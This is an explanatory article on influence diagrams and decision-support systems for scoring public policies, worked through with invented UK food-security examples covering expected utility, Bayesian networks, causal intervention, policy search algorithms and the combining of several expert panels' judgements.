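# Influence diagrams and decision-support systems for scoring public policies, with a UK food-security case

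## Decisions under uncertainty, networks of variables and household food security

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision. Its nodes represent the available choices, the uncertain quantities and the value of the possible results, and its arrows show which of these depend on which. The graph is paired with probabilities and values, from which an analyst can compute an average score for each course of action. Some public-policy researchers have built such graphs into decision-support systems, computer tools in which several groups of experts each supply the part they know about.

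These tools address ordinary problems, such as how a council should spend a fixed sum on reducing food poverty. It might hand out supermarket vouchers, or pay advisers who help people claim benefits they are missing. It has to choose before it knows next winter's food prices, local incomes or how many eligible households will come forward. Councils in England were in roughly this position in 2024 to 2025. According to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in its *Family Resources Survey* (2026), they had discretion over where to concentrate money from the Household Support Fund, a national scheme that helps with the cost of food, energy and water. The fund gave them £500 million for the six months to March 2025. Food prices are hard to foresee. They rose by a third globally in the first months of the war in Ukraine, according to the Economics Observatory, a website on which economists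 write about policy questions. Government policies on welfare, farming, employment and health also affect food security, as Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2021) point out in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the United Kingdom*.

### Expected utility

The standard rule for decisions under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the decision-maker considers a result, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

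Suppose the only uncertainty is whether food prices jump next year, and the council puts the probability of a jump at 0.3 (all figures here are invented). The council rates each policy's results from 0 to 100. Fixed-value cash vouchers rate 80 if prices stay steady but only 40 if they jump, because each voucher then buys less. Benefits advice rates 65 if prices stay steady and 55 if they jump.

- Vouchers: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68
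- Advice: 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 55 = 62

Vouchers score six points higher than advice. If the probability of a jump is p, vouchers score 80 − 40p and advice scores 65 − 10p, so the two are equal at p = 0.5. The council can therefore choose vouchers without a precise probability, as long as it is confident that a jump is less likely than not.

Utility need not be proportional to the quantity being valued. A risk-averse council, for example, would rather be certain of feeding 1,000 households than toss a coin between feeding 2,000 and feeding none, so it should give feeding 1,000 households more than half the utility of feeding 2,000. Barons and colleagues conclude that when one input is very speculative, a risk-averse decision-maker will tend to favour policies that work well across a wide range of values for that input.

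### Networks of variables

Real policies depend on many uncertain quantities, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no quantities have 1,024 joint outcomes, so a full description needs 1,023 separate probabilities (the last follows because all 1,024 add up to one), more than any expert could supply.

A Bayesian network represents quantities as nodes joined by arrows, each running from a parent to a child. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node. Prices and the quantity people buy affect each other, so drawing each as a single node would create a loop. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual remedy, which is to draw price and quantity once for each period, so that this month's price affects this month's quantity, which affects next month's price.

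Each node then needs only a conditional probability table, a list of the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Consider four variables, again with invented numbers. Food prices jump with probability 0.3. A household has a low income with probability 0.2. Both are parents of food insecurity:

| Food prices | Household income | Probability of food insecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
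| Jump | Low | 0.60 |
| Steady | Low | 0.40 |
| Jump | Adequate | 0.10 |
| Steady | Adequate | 0.05 |

Food insecurity is in turn the only parent of food-bank use, which has probability 0.3 in food-insecure households and 0.01 in the rest. The probability of any complete combination is the product of one entry from each table:

P(prices, income, insecurity, food bank) = P(prices) × P(income) × P(insecurity | prices, income) × P(food bank | insecurity)

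The bar means "given". The probability that prices jump in a year and a household has a low income, is food insecure and uses a food bank is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0108, or about one in ninety. Eight numbers specify the whole distribution, whereas a full list of joint probabilities would need fifteen. The saving grows with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need no more than 35 numbers.

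The saving comes from conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one adds no information about the other. In Shachter's simplest example, yesterday's stock price helps to predict tomorrow's only through today's. In the food example, a modeller who draws no arrow from income to food-bank use is claiming that income makes no further difference once we know whether a household is food insecure. That claim could well be false, because most food banks ask for a referral, often from a GP, a housing association or Citizens Advice, and low-income households may have more contact with these bodies.

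Observation can also make independent variables dependent. Shachter imagines a visitor who starts to sneeze at a friend's house and fears a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture. The scratches suggest a cat, and therefore an allergy, which makes a cold less likely even though colds and cat allergies are unrelated. The same happens in the invented food network, where prices and income start out independent. Learning that a household is food insecure raises the probability that its income is low from 0.20 to 0.64. Also learning that prices were steady raises it to 0.67, because this removes one competing explanation.

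A missing arrow is therefore a stronger statement than an arrow, because it rules out a dependence that an arrow would only allow. Shachter gives an example from bidding for contracts. For years the accepted model rested on a hidden assumption that a bidder who knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from rivals' bids. In fact, every bid is a separate, imperfect estimate of the same unknown value, so winning is evidence of having bid too much. In 1971 three analysts traced the mistaken assumption in the bidding for oil leases on the Gulf Coast, where it had cost companies many millions of dollars.

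### Adding decisions and values

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node. A decision node, usually a rectangle, lists the options. A utility node, often a diamond, gives the value of each result, and its parents are the attributes the decision-maker cares about, such as food insecurity and cost. An arrow from the decision to an uncertain quantity means that the choice changes that quantity's probabilities. If the council can choose vouchers or advice, the probability table for food insecurity needs one set of rows for vouchers and another for advice.

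An arrow into a decision node, unlike other arrows, means that the decision-maker knows the quantity at the tail before choosing. Suppose the council will see a forecast of food prices, either calm or alarming, before it commits its money. The modeller draws an arrow from the forecast to the decision, but none from next year's actual prices, which the council cannot see. The council then chooses a policy, a rule giving the option to take for each thing it may observe. Two possible forecasts and two measures, vouchers and advice, make four policies, including "vouchers whatever the forecast" and "vouchers if the forecast is calm, advice if it is alarming". The number of policies grows rapidly with more variables, so the field has algorithms for finding the best one.

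The American decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised influence diagrams in the 1970s as a compact alternative to the decision tree, which has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates the first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report from 1981 but did not appear in a journal until it was reprinted in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). It presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can follow. Computer scientists were slower to adopt influence diagrams. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to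 the original version's lack of formal underpinning and explains that research focused on Bayesian networks instead.

### Observing a variable and setting it

In the DWP survey for 2024 to 2025, 77% of households on an income-related benefit were food secure, compared with 91% of all households. Low income leads people both to claim benefits and to go short of food, so this gap does not show that benefits cause food insecurity. An analyst who filled in a conditional probability table from these figures and used it to score a cut in benefits would wrongly conclude that they do.

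Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) illustrates this with the textbook example of a barometer. High readings go with good weather, and daily records fit an arrow from weather to barometer as well as they fit the reverse. However, only the graph with the arrow from weather to barometer correctly predicts that moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network need not be causal, but those that carry the effects of a decision in an influence diagram must be.

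Researchers write do(X = x) for setting a variable X to the value x, and the calculation differs from ordinary conditioning in one step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one household in five has a low income, and that a benefit reaches 80% of low-income households and 5% of the others. The benefit lowers the rate of food insecurity from 50% to 35% among low-income households and from 5% to 4% among the others.

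Four in five recipients of the benefit have low incomes, so the food insecurity rate observed among recipients is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 4% = 28.8%. Only one in twenty non-recipients has a low income, so their observed rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.25%. The benefit therefore looks harmful. To find the effect of setting the benefit, the analyst keeps the income mix of the whole population, in which one in five has a low income. The rate is then 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 4% = 10.2% if everyone receives the benefit and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% if no one does, so the benefit cuts food insecurity by about four percentage points.

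In graph terms, setting a variable removes the arrows that lead into it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a garden sprinkler whose running time normally depends on the season. Once somebody fixes the time at ten minutes, the season no longer affects it. Treating arrows as causal is a demanding assumption, but it lets a network predict the effects of setting its variables. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) uses the example of school attendance and graduation, with socio-economic status as a common cause of both. A causal network of these variables also gives the distribution that results from each of the eighteen possible ways of setting one or two of them. Without the causal assumptions, specifying those distributions would take thirty more numbers.

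Influence diagrams can represent an intervention on a variable as a decision. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define an atomic intervention as a decision whose options are to leave a variable alone or set it to one of its possible values. The decision must affect everything else only through that variable. Real measures seldom meet this condition. A voucher scheme changes food budgets, but it may also bring families into contact with advisers, or put off people who dislike showing vouchers at a till. Horvitz describes work by David Matheson and James Matheson on such side effects, which models usually omit.

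### Measuring household food insecurity

Household food insecurity is the lack of reliable means to get enough adequate food. Surveys measure it by asking people about their experiences, and British surveys use questions from the United States. The *U.S. Household Food Security Survey Module* (2012), from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, has eighteen questions. Ten are about the household and its adults, and the other eight are asked only of households with children. The first three ask whether it was often, sometimes or never true that people worried about food running out, that the food they bought did not last, and that they could not afford balanced meals. Later questions ask about smaller or skipped meals, hunger, weight loss and whole days without eating, in each case for lack of money. "Yes", "often" and "sometimes" each score a point, as do answers showing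 that a hardship recurred.

| Food security | Ten questions (no children) | Eighteen questions (with children) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Low | 3–5 | 3–7 |
| Very low | 6–10 | 8–18 |

Households in the bottom two rows count as food insecure. If a household answers "never" to the first three adult questions, the interviewer can skip the rest to save time.

The latest official UK-wide figures come from DWP, which published results in March 2026 from interviews with about 16,300 households between April 2024 and March 2025. It found that 9% of households were food insecure, with 4% having low and 5% very low food security. The rate was 12% in households with children, 14% in those with a disabled adult and 28% among social renters.

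A second official survey, the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), found a much higher rate. It covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 21% of the 5,898 adults who took part between May and August 2025 were food insecure. Both surveys use the ten-question scale, but DWP asks about the last 30 days and the agency about the last twelve months, which also includes households whose food insecurity has since ended. DWP counts households, mostly through face-to-face interviews, while the agency counts adults through a self-completed questionnaire. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. Public Sector Catering reported that the charity Food Foundation put the rate at 12% of UK households in January 2026, counting a household as food insecure if it answered yes to any of three questions about the past month.

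None of these surveys measures hunger directly, and respondents may understate the worst experiences. Gregory (2020), summarised in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Security in the U.S.*, estimated that under-reporting lowered measured food insecurity in the United States by one to three percentage points in 2007 to 2015. The choice of survey matters most when a policy's score depends on how many households it would reach. Models that start from survey estimates of 9% and 21% may rank vouchers and advice in the same order but lead to different conclusions about whether either is worth its cost.

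### Evidence about the scores

Four kinds of evidence can help a council judge how far to trust an expected utility score, especially when the graph behind it lacks an important variable. Mathematical proofs can establish that a method finds the best policy for a given graph and probabilities, but not that the graph is correct. The food-security system that Barons and colleagues built at the University of Warwick is a single case, but it shows whether real panels and data can produce a score, and what its builders had to leave out. In studies of experts, researchers compare people's probabilities and graphs with known answers to measure the quality of a system's inputs. Trials and observations of systems in use can show whether people decide better with the scores than without them.

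## How an influence diagram computes the best policy

*The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) defines an influence diagram by six parts: the uncertain variables, the decisions, the value nodes, the graph that joins them, the probability tables, and a function for each value node that assigns a number to every combination of its parents' values. The total utility is the sum of the value nodes' numbers.

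A policy s contains one rule for each decision. (Papers in this field often call the whole set of rules a strategy and keep "policy" for a single rule.) Let s(d | parents of d) equal 1 if the rule picks option d and 0 if it does not. The probability of a complete combination x of outcomes and decisions is then

P_s(x) = ∏ P(c | parents of c) × ∏ s(d | parents of d)

where the left-hand product runs over the uncertain variables and the right-hand one over the decisions. The policy's expected utility is

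EU(s) = Σ P_s(x) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …]

with the sum taken over every combination x. Combinations that the policy would never produce have a zero in the decision product, so they drop out. The best policy has the highest EU, or the lowest if the value nodes count losses. Rules may also pick options at random, but a random mixture cannot have a better average than the best option in it.

### A grant, food prices and a forecast

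Suppose a council must decide whether to pay a cash grant to poorer households or do nothing (all figures are invented). Food prices next year will be high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6. If the council does nothing, 20% of households will be food insecure when prices are high and 10% when they are low. With the grant, the shares are 12% and 8%. The council wants to minimise its loss, which is one point for each percentage point of food insecurity, plus four points for the cost of the grant if it pays one.

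| Option | Loss if prices are high | Loss if prices are low | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 |
| Grant | 12 + 4 = 16 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 12 = 13.6 |

The grant is better, but by only 0.4 points. If the probability of high prices is p, the expected loss is 10 + 10p for doing nothing and 12 + 4p for the grant, so the grant is better whenever p is above one third.

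If the council could know next year's prices before choosing, the graph would have an extra arrow from prices to the decision. The council would pay the grant if prices were going to be high (a loss of 16 against 20) and do nothing if they were going to be low (10 against 12). Its expected loss would be 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.4, which is 1.2 points lower than the 13.6 it expects without knowing prices. This difference is the value of information, the most that the council should pay to find out. Since the grant costs four points, knowing the price for certain is worth 30% of the grant's cost. Information has value only if it could change the decision, and here it does so only in low-price years, when the council saves two points by not paying a grant it would otherwise have paid.

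Nobody can sell the council certainty, but it might buy a forecast. Suppose the forecast is alarming before 80% of high-price years and before 25% of low-price years, and calm otherwise. The council then has four policies:

| Policy | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Grant if the forecast is alarming, nothing if it is calm | 13.02 |
| Grant whatever the forecast | 13.6 |
| Nothing whatever the forecast | 14 |
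| Nothing if the forecast is alarming, grant if it is calm | 14.58 |

The forecast is worth 13.6 − 13.02 = 0.58 points, a little under half the value of certainty.

### Removing nodes one at a time

With four policies, an analyst can score them all. Larger diagrams need a faster method, and Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave one that works directly on the diagram, without first turning it into a decision tree. The analyst removes one node at a time and adjusts the remaining numbers so that the best expected utility stays the same. In the grant example this takes five steps.

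1. Remove food insecurity. Prices and the grant determine it, so the analyst can write the loss directly in terms of those two. This gives the four losses in the first table: 20, 10, 16 and 12.
2. Reverse the arrow from prices to the forecast. An alarming forecast has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.47. High prices then have probability 0.32 / 0.47 = 0.68 after an alarming forecast and 0.08 / 0.53 = 0.15 after a calm one.
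3. Remove prices by averaging over them. After an alarming forecast, doing nothing has an expected loss of 16.81 and the grant 14.72. After a calm forecast, the figures are 11.51 and 12.60.
4. Remove the decision by taking the lower loss in each case, and note the rule: grant if alarming, nothing if calm.
5. Remove the forecast by averaging: 0.47 × 14.72 + 0.53 × 11.51 = 13.02.

The analyst removes variables from the diagram in reverse time order, starting with those the council cannot see when it makes its last decision, then that decision, then the observations it was based on. If there are several decisions, they repeat the cycle until a single number is left.

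The reversed arrow in step 2 is not causal, but this does not affect the result here because nobody sets the forecast. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* states the rule for reversing an arrow as a theorem, quoted in *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012). The analyst may reverse an arrow only if no other directed path runs between the same two nodes, because otherwise the reversal would create a cycle. Each node then inherits the other's parents, so its table can grow. The analyst can delete a variable without any arithmetic if nobody observes it and it has no children. Food-bank use would be such a variable if the council's loss did not count it.

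An influence diagram takes less computation than a decision tree because it avoids repeating work. The tree for the forecast problem has eight end points (two forecasts, two options, two price levels), although there are only four different losses. Suppose the council faces the same choice for ten winters, each winter's prices depend on the previous winter's, and the council always learns the previous winter's prices before choosing. Suppose also that a grant affects only its own winter. The full tree then has 8¹⁰ end points, more than a billion. An analyst who works backwards from the tenth winter needs only sixteen combinations for each winter (the previous winter's price, the forecast, the option and the current winter's price), or 160 in all. At each step, two numbers summarise all the later winters, the best expected loss after a high-price winter and the best expected loss after a low-price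 one.

### Perfect recall

Those tables stay small because last winter's price is all the council needs to know about the past. If the council never learned the true prices and had only the forecasts, each old forecast would still be weak evidence about current prices, and by the tenth winter the council could have seen any of 1,024 sequences of forecasts. The rule for that winter would have to name an option for each sequence, so there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2012) notes the general problem that the standard methods can scale badly with the length of the sequence of decisions.

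In a traditional influence diagram, decisions are assumed to come in a single fixed order, and whoever takes a decision is assumed to remember every earlier decision and observation (perfect recall). Under these assumptions, working backwards always finds the best policy, though that policy may be very large.

Public bodies often fit neither assumption. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and a housing department and a welfare team may act at the same time without seeing each other's choices. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced limited-memory influence diagrams for such cases. In these diagrams, information from earlier decisions is available to a later one only if an arrow into the later decision's node shows it.

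In their example, a pig breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig and may inject it, at a cost of 100 kroner. The test detects the disease in 80% of ill pigs and wrongly signals it in 10% of healthy ones. With the best policy, a breeder who keeps full records can expect 729 kroner, and one who keeps none and knows only the pig's age and this month's test result can expect 727. The policy without records is much simpler, because the breeder never injects in the first month and after that injects whenever the test is positive.

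To find that rule, Lauritzen and Nilsson used a procedure called single policy updating. It starts from a complete policy, such as tossing a coin for every decision, which has an expected value of 644 kroner. It then finds the best rule for one decision while holding the others fixed, and moves on to the next. Improving the third month's rule raised the value to 667, the second month's to 690 and the first month's to 727. Another round changed nothing, so the procedure stopped.

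### Where local improvement stops

Single policy updating stops when no change to a single rule can improve the policy, but changing several rules at once still might. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) shows this with a fire station that has three units. Sending a unit subtracts 1 point, and putting out the fire adds 3.5 points but takes all three units. Sending all three is best, with a value of 0.5. Sending none has a value of 0, and a procedure that changes one unit's orders at a time gets stuck there, because sending one unit loses a point and achieves nothing. The procedure also ends at 0 if it starts with a coin toss deciding whether each unit goes. When it reconsiders the first unit, there is a one in four chance that both others go, so sending that unit adds 0.875 points on average and subtracts 1. The first unit therefore stays at the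 station, and then so do the others.

A council's departments would be in the same position if their measures worked only in combination, for example if a grant reached people only when an outreach team told them about it.

How often this happens depends on the problem. Mauá and colleagues ran single policy updating on randomly generated chains of decisions and compared the results with the true optimum. In most cases it came within 10% of the best score. With ten decisions and 20 states per variable, it fell short by 10% or more on a quarter of the diagrams, and the shortfall reached 70% in some tests. These percentages depend on where the utility scale starts. In the fire example, the same decisions fall short by 100% on the original scale (0 instead of 0.5) but by 11% once all utilities are shifted to be non-negative (4 instead of 4.5).

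Lauritzen and Nilsson worked out when local improvement is sure to find the best overall policy. The analyst looks for a decision whose best rule is the same whatever rules the other decisions follow. After finding that rule, the analyst treats the decision as an ordinary uncertain variable with known probabilities and looks for another such decision. If this works for every decision, the resulting policy is the best one. It always works for diagrams with perfect recall, but it fails at the fire station because each unit should go only if the other two do.

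Where the condition fails, an analyst can still limit the possible error by solving an easier problem in which the decision-makers know more than they really do. Extra knowledge cannot make the best policy worse, so the best score in the easier problem is at least as high as the best score in the real one. Lauritzen and Nilsson let the pig breeder know the pig's true health last month, which no breeder could observe, and found a best value of 732 kroner. So no policy for the forgetful breeder could beat 727 by more than five kroner. In this case they could also check all 64 policies, and 727 was the best score.

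### The worst case

Scoring a single policy is usually manageable. The time depends mainly on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree, which determines how many variables the calculation must handle together. Finding the best policy is harder because there are so many candidates. Mauá and colleagues proved that for limited-memory diagrams the problem is NP-hard, even if the graph has a treewidth of two and no loops when the arrows' directions are ignored, and each variable has at most three states. An algorithm that solved every such diagram in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

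Even a nearly best policy can be hard to find. If variables can have any number of states and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed percentage of the best, and every fast algorithm will do very badly on some large diagrams.

If both the treewidth and the number of states per variable stay below fixed limits, an algorithm by Mauá and colleagues comes within any chosen margin ε of the best score, in time that grows only as a power of the diagram's size and of 1/ε. It splits the graph into m connected pieces and carries a collection of partial policies from one piece to the next. At each piece it groups the partial policies whose numbers differ by a factor of no more than 1 + ε/2m, and keeps one from each group. The errors multiply across the pieces, but (1 + ε/2m)^m never exceeds 1 + ε, so the final policy is within the margin.

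Some large problems can still be solved exactly, despite the difficulty of the worst cases. An exact algorithm by the same authors discards any partial policy that another one matches or beats in every circumstance. It solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible policies.

Search matters little for many public decisions. A council comparing four fixed packages of measures only has to calculate four expected utilities, and the hard part is getting the probabilities. Search becomes important when the council can respond to what it learns, or when several departments choose at once.

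### Turning the diagram into an integer program

Existing software does not fully support diagrams with limited memory. According to Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), GeNIe's default algorithm assumes perfect recall, while Hugin's, single policy updating, can stop before it reaches the best policy. Their method, published in January, is one of a family that rewrites the diagram as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can solve these problems and prove that a solution is the best one.

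The formulation has two sets of variables. A rule variable equals 1 if the policy picks a given option after a given observation, and 0 otherwise. An observation variable represents one combination of decisions and the uncertain quantities seen before deciding, and equals 1 if the policy is compatible with that combination. Its weight in the sum is the combination's contribution to expected utility, averaged over everything unobserved.

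The grant example has four observation variables. The formulation needs positive utilities, so let utility be 100 minus the loss:

| Forecast | Option | Contribution to expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | Grant | 40.08 |
| Alarming | Nothing | 39.10 |
| Calm | Grant | 46.32 |
| Calm | Nothing | 46.90 |

Three groups of constraints make the variables describe a real policy:

- For each observation, the rule variables add up to 1, so the policy picks exactly one option.
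- An observation variable can be above 0 only if the rule variables pick the options in it.
- For each combination of observed quantities, the observation variables add up to at most 1.

The solver selects 40.08 and 46.90, which total 86.98, a loss of 13.02 as before. Only the rule variables have to be restricted to whole numbers. The observation variables then go to 0 or 1 anyway, because every contribution is positive and the solver makes each variable as large as the constraints allow. The last group of constraints speeds up the solver. It starts with a relaxed problem in which the rule variables may be fractions, and tighter constraints bring the relaxed answer closer to the real one, which leaves less to search.

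An earlier formulation, Decision Programming, has a variable for every complete combination, including quantities that nobody observes. The grant example therefore needs eight variables instead of four, because prices are included. The difference grows quickly. In a turbine-maintenance test problem with six states for each uncertain quantity, the new formulation has about 70,000 variables and Decision Programming has about 90 million.

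Terho and colleagues compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with a third, the rooted junction tree, which groups the variables into a tree of overlapping clusters. For each problem and size, they generated 50 cases with random probabilities and utilities and allowed each case one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives average total times in seconds with the solver's default settings. The objective is to maximise the average over the worst fifth of outcomes in the lake problem, and expected utility in the other two.

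| Problem | New formulation | Rooted junction tree | Decision Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbine maintenance, 3 states | 2.6 | 42 | None solved |
| Turbine maintenance, 6 states | 1,111 | None solved | None solved |
| Oil drilling, 6 possible tests | 10 | 804 | 1,878 |
| Oil drilling, 7 possible tests | 107 | None solved | None solved |
| Lake water quality, 9 states | 1.1 | 3,080 (37 of 50 solved) | None solved |

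Solver speed affects accuracy as well as convenience. Most methods divide each continuous quantity, such as a price, into a few ranges, and a slow solver forces the analyst to use coarser ones. If the grant example has only "high" and "low" prices, it treats a 2% rise and a 9% rise alike when both fall in the same range.

The new formulation's size grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities, and with eight possible oil tests it ran out of memory. The rooted junction tree remains better for problems that repeat the same structure each period, and for a version of the oil problem in which the driller can see one test's result before ordering the next. The new formulation suits a council choosing a policy once, with few decisions and many uncertain quantities. A budget that the council revises every year using the previous year's results looks more like a repeating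 problem.

### Goals other than the average

Working backwards relies on averages and generally cannot handle other goals, but integer programs can. One such goal is conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 20%. A council might prefer it if one very bad winter would do damage that several good ones could not undo.

In the grant example, this changes the best policy. If the council follows the forecast, it has an 8% chance of a loss of 20, which happens when prices are high after a calm forecast and it has paid no grant. The rest of its worst 20% of outcomes are losses of 16, so the average over the worst fifth is (0.08 × 20 + 0.12 × 16) / 0.2 = 17.6. If it always pays the grant, that average is 16. A council that cares only about bad outcomes should therefore pay the grant whatever the forecast, although this raises its average loss by 0.58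 points.

The same program can include limits on probabilities. The council might require the chance of 20% of households being food insecure to stay below 5%, which rules out following the forecast because that policy has an 8% chance. Setting the permitted probability to zero makes the limit strict, as with a budget that no policy may exceed. An analyst can also rank the policies by repeatedly excluding the best one and solving again. This may help a council when the best policy is politically impossible and the next one scores almost as well.

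### What a proof of optimality covers

A proof that a policy is optimal takes the graph, the numbers and the list of options as given. In the grant example, a mistake in any of the three can change which policy the diagram ranks best.

If the true probability of high prices is 0.3, not 0.4, the expected loss is 13 for doing nothing and 13.2 for the grant, so doing nothing becomes the better policy.

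An option that nobody listed can be better than all the listed ones. Suppose the council could instead pay for benefits advice, which costs one point and leaves 14% of households food insecure when prices are high and 9% when they are low. The expected loss would be 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12, which is lower than under the best policy with the forecast, and lower even than if the council chose between the grant and nothing with perfect knowledge of prices.

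The graph can be wrong too. The council drew no arrow from the grant to food prices, and so assumed that the grant does not affect them. If a large grant led local shops to charge more, and raised the probability of high prices from 0.4 to 0.55, the grant's expected loss would be 14.2 and the council should do nothing. Every algorithm described above would still recommend the grant, because it is provably the better option in the diagram the council drew.

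## Combining the judgements of several expert panels

One analyst could supply every number in the grant example, but a diagram of a whole food system would need numbers on crop yields, import prices, supply chains, household incomes and the effects of poor diet on health and schooling, and nobody is expert in all of these. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, give two reasons why a single probability model of such a system is usually impractical. The model could contain hundreds of thousands of variables, and no single body could honestly endorse every probability in it. Specialists also keep revising their own parts as data arrive, so the full model would soon be out of date.

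Specialists' existing models can contradict each other when they are joined together. Oil prices, for example, affect how much food farms produce, what it costs to transport and whether households can get to the shops. If three groups each use their own oil-price forecast, the combined score may describe a future that none of them expects. Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, recommend taking shared variables out of the separate models and giving each variable to one panel. Flooding can disrupt the production and distribution of food, so one panel forecasts flood risk and the others use its probabilities as inputs.

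An integrating decision support system (IDSS) combines the outputs of several panels into one expected utility score for each policy. The panels first agree a shared frame, and each then supplies probabilities only for its own field. Smith and colleagues treat the result as the beliefs of one imaginary person, the supraBayesian, who adopts each panel's judgements in its field. Their theory sets out when these judgements are coherent, meaning that they all fit into one probability distribution. They developed it while working with Warwickshire County Council on food poverty.

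### What the panels agree in advance

The frame consists of three agreements:

- On policies, everyone agrees which ones the system will compare. Formally, there is an agreed set D, and every policy d that the system scores belongs to it. In Warwickshire, D contained the lawful ways of carrying out central government cuts to services for people in need.
- On utilities, everyone agrees which outcomes count and what kind of function values them. Formally, the utility U(y, d) of outcomes y under policy d belongs to an agreed class of functions. The Warwickshire officials chose educational attainment, health, social unrest and cost.
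- On structure, everyone agrees what the variables are and which of them are irrelevant to which others. Formally, the variables are Y = (Y₁, …, Yₘ), where Yᵢ is the part that belongs to panel i. The unknown quantities that the panels must estimate, such as the probabilities in their tables, are θ = (θ₁, …, θₘ). The agreement is a set of conditional independence statements about Y and θ.

None of the agreements contains a probability, so people from different disciplines can argue about them in ordinary language. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, add that the members must work as one body and accept who is expert on what.

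Structure is the hardest of the three to settle. If experts disagree strongly about whether one variable affects another, Barons and colleagues advise drawing an arrow between them at first, unless most think the effect is weak. Starting with the arrow is cautious because leaving it out is the stronger claim. Further discussion usually resolves the disagreement. If it does not, the analyst can test whether the arrow changes the scores.

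### Adequate, sound and distributed

A system is adequate if the supraBayesian can use the panels' summaries to calculate one definite score, the expected utility Ū(d), for every policy d in D and every utility function in the agreed class.

Panels can fail this test by reporting the wrong quantity. In an invented example, one panel reports that 10% of batches of a food are contaminated, and another that safety controls fail on 20% of batches. The share of batches that are contaminated and also get past the controls could be anything from 0 to 10%. If the second panel instead reports that controls fail on 30% of contaminated batches, the share is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, and the council can score a policy on how much it reduces that share.

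A system is sound if one rational person could hold all the panels' judgements at once. Formally, it must be adequate, and anyone who accepts the agreed structure must be able to coherently adopt as their own each panel i's distribution for Yᵢ given θᵢ and its beliefs about θᵢ.

A system is distributed if each panel can do its work without consulting the others. Formally, the supraBayesian's beliefs are functions of beliefs that the panels calculate on their own. In such a system, a crop panel could revise its forecasts after a harvest survey, and the system could update every policy's score without the panels having to meet.

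### Panel independence

All this depends on panel independence, which requires the unknowns θ₁, …, θₘ to be independent of each other under any policy d, given the evidence admitted into the system. Learning the true value of one panel's unknowns would then not change anybody's beliefs about another's.

Scores usually contain products of different panels' unknowns, so the panels' averages may not be enough to calculate them. Suppose the first panel thinks the contamination rate is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability, and the second thinks the same about the failure rate of controls on contaminated batches. Each reports an average of 20%. If the two rates are independent, the expected share of batches that are contaminated and get through is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the rates are high or low together, perhaps because badly run factories have both more contamination and weaker controls, the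 share is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 2 = 5%. The panels report the same averages in both cases.

Smith and colleagues write a policy's score as the average of a sum of terms, each of which is a product with one factor for each panel involved. With panel independence, the average over θ of each product is the product of the panels' own averages:

Ū(d) = Σ_B E[ ∏ τᵢ,B(Y, d) × ρ̄ᵢ,B(Y, d) ]

The sum runs over groups B of panels, and the product over the panels i in each group. The τ factors are functions that panel i already knows. Each ρ̄ᵢ,B is the factor containing θᵢ, averaged over panel i's uncertainty about θᵢ, so the panel can calculate it alone. Without independence, someone would have to average over every panel's unknowns jointly, which would again require the single overall model.

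Panels also have to stay independent as they learn. Smith and colleagues prove that an adequate system is sound and distributed if four things hold:

- The admitted evidence consists of what all panels share plus what each panel has about its own field.
- A panel's private evidence depends only on its own unknowns.
- No panel has used private evidence that another panel would want for its own estimates.
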